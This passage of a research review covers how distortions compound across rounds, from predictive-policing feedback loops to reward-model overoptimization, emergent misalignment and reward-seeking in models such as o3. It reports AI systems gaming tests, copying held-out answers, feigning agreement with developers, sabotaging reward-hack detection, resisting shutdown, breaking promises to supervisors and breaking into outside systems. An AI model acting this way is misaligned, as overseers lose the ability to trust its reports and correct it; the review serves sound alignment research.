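The bank in the lending example sees how every loan turns out, but a police department that relies on patrols sees only the crimes in the places it visits. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this as an urn of colored balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, and its color shows the neighborhood. The department draws a ball at random to decide where to send the next patrol, then puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color.

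Suppose neighborhoods A and B have the same crime rate, but the old records show 6 crimes in A and 4 in B. Each patrol is assigned at random, in proportion to the recorded crimes, and adds one crime to the record wherever it goes. The first patrol has a 60 percent chance of going to A. If it does, the records show 7 and 4, and the chance that the next patrol goes to A rises to 64 percent. Another patrol to A raises it to 67 percent. If the first patrol goes to B instead, A's chance falls to 55 percent.

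Averaged over both possibilities, A's chance after the first patrol is still exactly 60 percent, and the average stays there after every later patrol. The original bias therefore neither grows nor shrinks on average, which corresponds to a carry-over factor of 1. In any one city, early luck can push the share far from 60 percent. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share less, so the share settles with no tendency to return to 50 percent.

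Unequal crime rates make the bias grow. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 60 percent of the time in A and 40 percent of the time in B, and the urn starts with five balls of each color. Ignoring chance, the records develop like this:

| Records from A | Records from B | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 320 | 80 | 80% |
| 2,560 | 320 | 89% |

A has 60 percent of the crime, but its share of patrols passes 60 percent and keeps rising toward 100. The odds of a patrol going to A double from each row to the next, but each doubling takes six or seven times as many patrols as the one before. A's share therefore rises slowly, and a department that watched for a few months might think the shares had settled.

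Ensign and colleagues' correction changes only the records fed into the system, so a department could use it without changing the prediction software. After a patrol finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two colors differ. The department therefore keeps a smaller share of the records from a neighborhood that was more likely to be patrolled. With 80 percent of patrols going to A, the original rule adds 0.48 records from A and 0.08 from B per patrol, a ratio of 6 to 1. The second draw keeps 20 percent of A's records and 80 percent of B's, which leaves 0.096 and 0.064. This restores the true ratio of 3 to 2 but discards about 70 percent of the records.

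The correction works only if every neighborhood has some chance of being patrolled and the department knows what that chance was. If the software always picks the top-ranked neighborhood, there are no patrol records from the others to rebalance. Patrols must also be equally good at finding crime everywhere. If officers stop more people in A than in B, the corrected records will still overstate crime in A.

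Residents' crime reports don't depend on where patrols go. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. In the example with unequal rates, suppose residents file one report for every patrol, and 60 percent of the reports come from A. A's share of patrols then settles at about 65 percent instead of approaching 100. The urn model leaves out deterrence, which could weaken the loop further. If patrols prevent crime where they go, as Perdomo and colleagues suggest, they will find less of it there.

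### Selection without intent

A measure can also shape the next round by affecting who remains to take part in it. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates labs that compete on the number of results they publish, though none of them tries to game the measure. One in ten of the hypotheses they test is true. Labs that put more effort into each study get fewer false positives but finish fewer studies, and positive results are much easier to publish than negative ones. From time to time an old lab closes and a productive one founds a successor, which copies its methods with small random changes.

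In the model, a lab that detects 80 percent of true effects and works at effort e has a false-positive rate of 0.8/(1 + 0.2e), and it completes studies at a relative speed of 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. This gives the following output:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Relative speed | Positive results per period | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 0.63 | 0.08 | 36% |
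| 15 | 20% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one, mostly because it gets so many false positives. In the simulation, effort falls over the generations, stopping only when it can't go any lower, and false discoveries come to dominate the literature.

Smaldino and McElreath also let labs repeat one another's studies and punished labs whose results failed to replicate, but this did not stop the decline. In a 2023 correction, they explain that a programming error made every lab use the initial replication rate instead of its own, so how often a lab replicated studies could not affect its success. They report that fixing the error leaves the conclusions unchanged. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an attempt to rebuild the model, begun independently of Smaldino and McElreath.

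The table shows why publishing negative results would not be a sufficient remedy. If negative results counted as much as positive ones, a lab's output would depend only on its speed. The least careful lab's advantage would fall from almost ninefold to 1.6-fold, so low-effort labs would still win, but more slowly. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* examines this remedy and another, in which funders choose at random among proposals that pass a threshold for rigor. The lotteries are effective at reducing false discoveries, particularly when more negative results are also published. They address the cause of the decline, since a lab can no longer get more funding by publishing more.

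The simulation shows that rewarding output can be enough to ruin methods, but it doesn't measure how fast this happens in real science. There, supervisors teach students habits that are not purely copied from published work, and a reputation for careless work can end a career. The model would better fit a company that repeatedly kept the highest-scoring of several AI agents and built the next version from it, because software can be copied almost perfectly.

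### Why traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning also selects, but among behaviors within a single model. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about why a model picks up a bad habit with quantities that researchers can compare.

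The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to give an equation of this general kind. It applies to GRPO, a training method in which a model makes several attempts at each task, and training reinforces an attempt in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. Let π be the share of attempts that show some behavior, and L the logarithm of its odds, π/(1 − π). Then

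dL/dt ≈ 2κηg π(1 − π)

where κη is a learning constant for the training recipe and g is the advantage in reward of attempts that show the behavior over attempts that don't. If g is positive the behavior spreads, and if g is negative it retreats. The factor π(1 − π) is there because training needs both kinds of attempt to compare. It can't reinforce a behavior that never appears.

If g stays constant, going from 1 to 2 percent of attempts takes about twice as long as going from 2 to 4 percent, and nearly four times as long as going from 4 to 8 percent. A rare behavior therefore compounds, and a check early in training can miss it. Growth slows past 50 percent, and going from 98 to 99 percent takes as long as going from 1 to 2 percent.

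In the report, the researchers tested a related equation, in which the reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. After fitting the learning constant on one run, they predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, higher than that of predictions based on the model's best attempts alone. Gains leveled off as the attempts became more alike. The researchers could also predict how much changes to the reward function would suppress misbehavior.

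A trait can spread without earning any reward. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) studies the length of a model's answers. For a given prompt, longer answers tended to earn lower rewards, yet training made answers longer. This happens because behaviors share parameters, and some combinations of parameters move 10 to 100 times more readily than most. When training pushes the model along one of these, length can increase as a side effect. Similarly, breeding animals for one trait changes others that share its genes, and the paper's equation mirrors one from quantitative genetics. Changing the prompts and the limit on answer length reversed the trend. A developer who checks only whether an unwanted behavior earns reward could therefore miss one that training is spreading.

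Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favor strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training updates. If they are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 1,000 updates of practice. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, it gets 10. A strategy that works everywhere gets practice from all 10,000 in both cases.

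*Physics of RL* finds this effect in a toy model. Even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety makes it dominate by the end of training. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Like reward-seeking, arithmetic, careful reading and honest attempts at the task also carry over, because they are useful almost everywhere. Variety favors all of these general strategies over narrow tricks, but it does not determine which of them wins. If the graders are accurate, an agent that does the task and an agent that pleases the grader behave alike and earn the same reward. If the graders are flawed, the agent that pleases the grader earns more.

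*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives a similar reason to expect reward-seeking: tracking the grader increases reward under almost any reward function. It compares four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 and finds that later versions sided more with the grader. This fits the idea that longer training encourages reward-seeking, but one run can't separate the effect of variety from that of more training.

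### More work than people can check

Rebalancing records, funding rigorous labs and repairing graders all require somebody to check the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model how much checking people can afford as AI approaches artificial general intelligence, or human-level ability across most tasks. They assign each task two costs:

- cost to automate = H / (K(A + P))
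- cost to check = w t / S

In the first, H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, and A and P are public and proprietary knowledge. In the second, t is the time before the true outcome becomes clear, S is the checker's experience, and w is the value of the checker's time. The delay t can range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment in a new company.

Doubling computing power halves the first cost but doesn't change the second. Hiring more experienced checkers may not help either, even though they work faster. If twice the experience doubles a checker's speed but triples their pay, checking costs 50 percent more.

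Agents can take over a task when automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. People can afford to check the task when checking costs less than the budget for checking. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can take over minus the share that people can afford to check. If the shares are 60 and 45 percent, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Catalini and colleagues argue that the gap tends to be self-reinforcing. Beginners gain experience by doing routine work, so when agents take over that work, fewer people become expert checkers. Experts also write down what they know to train agents, which makes automation cheaper still. Using AI to check AI gives false confidence if both have the same blind spots. Better monitoring tools and deliberate training for human checkers counteract this. For any given amount of oversight, agents stay aligned with what people want until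 the gap exceeds a certain size, after which they drift unless people become better at steering them.

Subtracting the share of tasks people can afford to check from the share agents can take over can hide the problem it is meant to measure. Suppose agents can take over 50 of 100 tasks and people can afford to check 50, but only 30 tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet agents can do 20 tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues separately define the verifiable share as the tasks that meet both conditions, which is 30 percent here. Subtracting that from the agents' 50 percent gives the correct gap of 20 percentage points.

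Agents may do an unchecked task well. The gap measures how much distortion is possible, and how much occurs depends on how well the agents' measures match people's goals. But people don't remove gaming they haven't noticed, so a lack of checking can keep the carry-over factor high in any of the other models.

### Comparing the channels

The models describe four channels through which a distortion can pass from one round to the next:

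| Channel | What passes to the next round | When the distortion grows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Outcomes and records that the last model influenced | People respond strongly in the direction of the prediction, or records come mostly from where the model sent someone | Independent records, or a ceiling such as everyone defaulting |
| Selection | The methods of the highest scorers | Careless methods score higher and successors copy them | Methods that can't get any worse, or rewards that don't depend on output |
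| Training | Behaviors the model already shows | Training reinforces the behavior, directly or as a side effect | Attempts that no longer differ |
| Checking capacity | The experience of human checkers | Automation gets cheaper faster than checking does | Better checking tools, or no tasks left to automate |

The evidence is strongest for training, where the Beam report made numerical predictions and compared them with hundreds of runs, but it fitted the constant to one training recipe. Testing the prediction about variety requires runs with the same amount of computation and the same graders that differ only in the number of environments.

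Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the bank deploys it. Real applicants learn, so they may react quite differently to a model in its third year than in its first. The urn model holds crime rates fixed, and Smaldino and McElreath assume that labs pass on their methods faithfully and that their success depends only on output. The measurability gap follows from assumed cost curves, and its growth depends on how fast expertise declines when beginners lose routine work.

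Each of these models also treats its channel in isolation, and that assumption may matter most. Suppose a gap in an agent's training data and a gap in human checking would each shrink by 20 percent a round if left alone. If each gap also adds 30 percent of its size to the other every round, because bad data mislead the checkers and weak checking lets in more bad data, their total grows by 10 percent a round. Someone who measured each channel separately would find a carry-over factor of 0.8 in both and wrongly conclude that the distortion was dying out.

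## Training experiments: what continued optimization does to a model

In a training experiment, researchers can hold most of these channels fixed and study one. The simplest design keeps the judge fixed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied how far developers can optimize a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgments to find out would have been too expensive, so they replaced the people with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold standard", and treated its scores as the true goal.

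The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used these comparisons to train much smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a language model against one of them. They did not use the gold model in the optimization, so it served as a held-out measure. Because it costs almost nothing to run, they could track the proxy score and the true score side by side.

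The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Increasing n optimizes harder for the small reward model's score.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidates, the highest-scoring answer on the proxy was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100 candidates, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model. Scores for single prompts are erratic, but averaged over many prompts they follow smooth curves.

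### Where the true score peaks

The curves depend on how far optimization has moved the model's answers from where they started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they separate. If d is its square root, the gain in the true score is

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

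Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data separately for each method. A larger β makes the gains fade sooner. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. To illustrate the first formula with hypothetical values, suppose that α is 1, β is 0.25, and the proxy score rises by 1 point per unit of d.

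| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Proxy gain | True gain | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 2.50 |

Searching over more answers improves the result up to about 150 answers. After that, the proxy score keeps rising while the answers get worse. The gap between the proxy and true scores equals βd², so once the number of answers, n, is large, each tenfold increase in n widens the gap by about the same amount, here 0.58 points. This growth is additive and doesn't compound, but it is enough to make the true score fall.

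Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000. The proxy score rose roughly in a straight line, but they found no simple formula that predicted it well.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also links its two constants, α and β, to variants of Goodhart's law. If normally distributed random error were the proxy's only flaw, the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. The paper therefore interprets the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the effect of regressional Goodhart. It attributes most of β to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads the model to produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

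Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat guessing. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the true score, while training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance and with almost the same proxy gap. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

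Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In these runs, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the true score, so it offered no benefit over stopping training early. Gao and colleagues suspect this finding is sensitive to the training settings.

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the recorded choices between answers, but they still lead to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the true goal and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains open. Correcting for answer length,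 a common shortcut, did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in the true score can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

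where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, the allowance or the term for the data, sets the limit.

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and they give no information about any others, so an optimizer can at best pick the best relevant answer among those. If quality is normally distributed, the best of N random answers is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with N.

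With p = 1, 600 comparisons support optimizing to a KL divergence of about 7, and 300,000 support about 13. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore justifies less than twice as much optimization, so a developer who increases both in proportion will optimize too far.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak true score. A curve in ln M fitted practically as well, at 99.0 percent, while curves in √M and M explained only 80 and 57 percent. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(ln M). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing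 returns than for the square root.

All the comparisons in this experiment used answers from the original model. Developers who train in rounds collect new comparisons using answers from the latest version, and those may be more useful.

### Renewing the measure

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict if developers trained a new reward model every so often. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Covering a distance d in k equal rounds then yields

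d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Four rounds that together cover the distance at which a single round would peak give 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4, times the single round's gain. If each round instead continues to its own peak, four rounds give four times the gain. On these assumptions the improvement never levels off, but the researchers expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. They left the experiment to others.

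*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers used a language model with 410 million parameters and a gold model with 7 billion in place of human judges. In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters on those choices, then optimized the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

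With the best settings, the gap between proxy and true score narrowed from round to round, and the true score achievable at a given KL divergence rose. In the first round, the true score collapsed and turned negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such divergences, however the researchers combined the comparisons. Most of the improvement came early, and for most methods it began to level off after three rounds. A small gap remained after the fourth.

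Average scores understated the gap between proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two scores and found that the mismatch grew again in every round as the model moved far from its starting point.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well but still far better than a single round. A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons had no more data than the first one, so its advantage came from training on the language model's current answers, including those that the previous reward model had scored too highly. Under Aouad and colleagues' law, quadrupling the data from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons would by itself raise the achievable gain by only about 10 percent.

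Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was a poor substitute for pooling when the reward models had 70 million parameters. When they had 160 million, averaging their scores or using the lowest score came close to matching pooling by the fourth round.

The choice of starting point mattered just as much. The most reliable variant discarded the optimized language model after each round and began again from the original. Another variant continued from the latest version, which is the case Gao and colleagues' assumptions describe. After that model overoptimized again in the second round, its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A compromise started each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result. It improved steadily on average, but the runs with the worst damage did not recover.

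Restarting discards any bad habits the model has learned, so they can reach the next round only through the data. The small gap that remains is mostly new and comes from optimizing hard against a better but still imperfect reward model. Continuing from the latest version lets the habits carry over, and there the damage lasted, perhaps partly because long optimization had made the model's answers too uniform. As the equation for how traits spread implies, training can't select between attempts that are all alike. The lasting damage is evidence of a carry-over factor near 1 for some habits, but nothing in the four rounds shows a factor above 1.

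These results call for caution, partly because the models are very small. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two language models gives some hope that the curves don't depend much on scale, but neither model was able to manipulate its grader. The gold model was also an unusually dependable judge. It judged outputs the same way in round four as in round one, while real raters tire, learn and change their preferences.

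Wolf and colleagues' experiment also could not reveal any fault that the reward model inherited from the gold model, because the fixed gold model's scores defined the true goal. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that models and their evaluators adapt to each other during training and often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. The experiment is therefore a good guide to training where each round brings fresh labels from a sound judge, but a poor one where the labels come from another model with similar weaknesses.

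### From one gamed task to others

A model that learns to game one measure may also start to behave differently outside the task its developers were optimizing. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for the broad bad behavior that can follow from narrow training on something much milder.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues collected over a thousand examples of harmless gaming on short tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three smaller models to imitate them. The models then gamed tasks they had not seen and, given a choice, preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and tried to avoid being shut down, though the examples contained neither behavior.

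Training on examples of gaming seems to lead to gaming on new tasks more dependably than it leads to broader misalignment. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 605 of Taylor and colleagues' examples mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. On 150 new tasks that offered an opportunity for gaming, the fine-tuned model scored 63.5 out of 100 for gaming, compared with 20.9 for the original. But it gave misaligned answers to only 0.8 to 1.4 percent of a set of broader questions, compared with 0.45 percent for the original. Taylor and colleagues had also found only weak effects of this kind.

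*Correct, Don't Delete* reports that a lighter fine-tuning recipe raised the gaming score by only 17 points in a preliminary test, so how strongly developers train a model matters as well as what they train it on. It also reports that dropping 151 of the 605 examples made no difference to the score, so a developer who finds and deletes a quarter of the bad examples may not reduce the gaming at all.

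Models usually learn to game tests by discovering during reinforcement learning that it earns reward, rather than by imitating examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to game tests, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to game them, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to feign agreement with its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts restored its good behavior in chat but left much of the misbehavior in agentic tasks.

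In runs where the training prompt presented gaming as acceptable, the model still gamed the tests more than 99 percent of the time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. This technique, known as inoculation prompting, plausibly works because rewarding a model for something it was told not to do teaches it to disregard what its developers want, while rewarding it for something they allowed does not.

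If that is right, the model's beliefs about gaming should matter, wherever they come from. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a version of this idea. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. They then trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions failed. As a control, they used a version of the environment without the loopholes. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

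This could mean that the permission has to be in the prompt when the model games the test. It could also mean that the documents never gave the model a firm belief, as the title suggests, or that reinforcement learning gradually removed it. With only four or five runs per condition, the experiment can't distinguish well between these explanations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also cites later evidence that inoculation prompting can leave undesirable behavior that stays hidden until particular cues trigger it.

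### Siding with the grader

A model that games a test might have learned one trick that happens to work, or it might adjust whatever it does to what it predicts will earn reward. Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect from the model's behavior because, with an accurate grader, it looks just like honest work.

Højmark and colleagues separate the two by giving two copies of the model opposite information. They train each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy tends to use the marks its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the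 grader rather than the leadership.

The documents give two authorities conflicting preferences because, in early trials, the researchers described the preference of only one, and models inferred that the others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style in those trials might therefore have been trying to please its users.

As a check, the researchers applied the method to three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. The method identified the right target in most cases, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favored the grader, and the training may not have been strong enough to overcome that.

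They then tested the four stages of o3's training run, all without safety training, using 36 fine-tuned versions of each. Between the earliest and latest stages, the model became more likely to side with the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership, and over an invented European law that served as a control. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so it had not simply become more obedient to whatever its documents described. This shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on longer, more realistic ones.

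In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. Some documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and others claimed the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
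|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that the grader valued honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one. Testing only under that belief would have suggested that training had made the model more trustworthy. Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as under the first condition. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

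Learning to game tests also seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to game the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that, after this training, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned how these models gamed their tests, so the models had learned something more general than those particular tricks, though the effect was on coding style, which is far less serious than sabotage.

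Four stages of a single run are too few to tell steady growth from compounding. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before models acted on them, so a finding of no effect in a new model might only mean that the documents had failed. The negative result in *Shallow Beliefs* could have the same explanation, since that paper relies on a similar technique.

Developers usually respond to misbehavior by training the model to stop, but this may not work if reward-seeking does grow in this way. A reward-seeking model might learn only that graders check for that behavior in that setting, and continue it elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues argue that this could happen but don't demonstrate it, although they cite earlier work in which safety training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Penalizing visible gaming can also teach a model to hide it.

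### Do narrow metrics distort general models?

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) generalizes from such failures in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*. Developers want a general model, but they train it with reinforcement learning on specific jobs, such as coding and legal work, and score it on narrow metrics, such as user approval or tasks completed. Each round of training readjusts the whole model's weights. Acemoglu suspects that the model overfits to each metric in turn, and that each new skill may distort what the model had already learned. He calls the result "distorted intelligence".

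As evidence, Acemoglu cites the security breaches of 2026, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic pursued their assigned tasks by breaking into outside systems. Those incidents are consistent with his account, but they can't show that the training metrics caused the behavior. Acemoglu himself says that nobody can know for sure, given how opaque the models are.

The controlled experiments support part of the argument by showing that training on a flawed measure can change a general model outside the task. Anthropic's model learned to game coding tests and then misbehaved in unrelated tasks, and later versions of o3 gave more weight to the grader even on matters of style.

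The experiments also suggest that the metric is only part of the cause. In the Anthropic experiments, the tests, the rewards and the rate of gaming were nearly the same with and without the permissive prompt, yet the spread to other behavior was very different. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, a model began gaming frequently, but its broader behavior hardly changed. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, repeated optimization did less damage in later rounds, as long as the researchers renewed the measure and restarted from the original model. Overfitting doesn't explain why a sentence in the prompt should matter so much, though it may adequately describe the boundary between proxy and true goal.

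Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to well-defined fields. Simplicity and resistance to gaming may conflict. The boat race score was very simple and was still gamed, and a simple metric usually leaves more unmeasured, which a model is then more likely to neglect. Confining models to well-defined fields fits van der Weij and colleagues' prediction about varied training, but a specialized model would lose some useful general habits along with the harmful ones.

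None of these experiments tests the most distinctive claim in Acemoglu's account, that distortions accumulate as developers train one model on one metric after another. A direct test would train several models, each on a sequence of unrelated tasks, and measure their behavior on something outside the sequence after each task. Half of the models would have accurate graders and half flawed ones. If the distortion grew equally in both groups, narrow training itself would be the cause. If it grew only in the group with flawed graders, developers could keep their general models but would need to fix the graders.

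## Experiments with single agents over many rounds

A developer can optimize an agent without training it, because an agent that sees its score and tries again is optimizing. Its weights stay fixed, so whatever passes from one round to the next must be something the agent reads, such as the earlier conversation, its own previous work or a user's repeated demands.

### Essays rewritten for a judge

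Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one language model play both the author and the judge of a college application essay. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. The author then revised it, and this cycle ran five times. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, starting from 23 essays written by people. As a held-out measure, three paid annotators rated every version on the same criteria, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

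With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human ratings leveled off after one revision or fell. The gap therefore grew over the rounds, although five rounds are too few to show its eventual size. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human ratings were rising again by the end.

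This was gaming rather than neglect, because the judge scored depth and style, among other qualities. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to cheat. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge made the same mistakes because they were the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fresh copy of the model also scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones.

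The shared conversation seems to matter more. The gap appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. But each of these settings had only 23 essays, so the experiment could have missed a modest gap.

### Pressure from a user

The judge in the essay experiment gave detailed advice. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) instead studied a user who looks only at the score and keeps demanding a higher one. They asked coding agents to build machine-learning models and reported each model's score on a public set of examples. The answers to those examples were in the agent's workspace, so it could use them as a shortcut. A private set, which the agent never saw, was the held-out measure.

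In a preliminary experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made five attempts at a classification task based on census records, with up to ten rounds per attempt. All ten attempts reached 100 percent accuracy on the public examples, while average accuracy on the private ones stayed near 81 percent. On average, GPT-5.4 first used the shortcut in round 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6.

The main experiment covered 34 tasks involving tables, text and images. Thirteen models attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per attempt, for a total of 1,326 runs. The agents exploited the public answers in 403 runs (30 percent). The paper's conclusion gives 462, but 403 fits the rates the paper reports for each family of models. GPT models exploited the answers in 61 percent of runs and Claude models in 27 percent, while DeepSeek and Llama models rarely did. Models that performed better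 on the private examples also tended to exploit the public answers more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds.

GPT-5.4 classified runs as exploitative or not. In a sample, its labels matched the majority of human annotators 92 percent of the time. Most of its errors were exploitative runs it missed, so the true rate of exploitation may be somewhat higher.

In these experiments, the gap between public and private scores tends to appear suddenly. The GPT models mostly copied the answers, and many of their runs stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score. The Claude models more often trained on the answers, and their gap was smaller. The gap also varied by task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 on the public examples and 0.97 on the private ones in a Russian text task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 on the public examples and 0.00 on the private ones in a task that involved locating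 Japanese characters in images.

Copying the answers is gaming, and it can lead to neglect, because an agent with a perfect score has little reason to keep improving the underlying model. GPT-5.4 exploited the public answers in 97 percent of its runs, but it ranked only slightly above the middle on private results.

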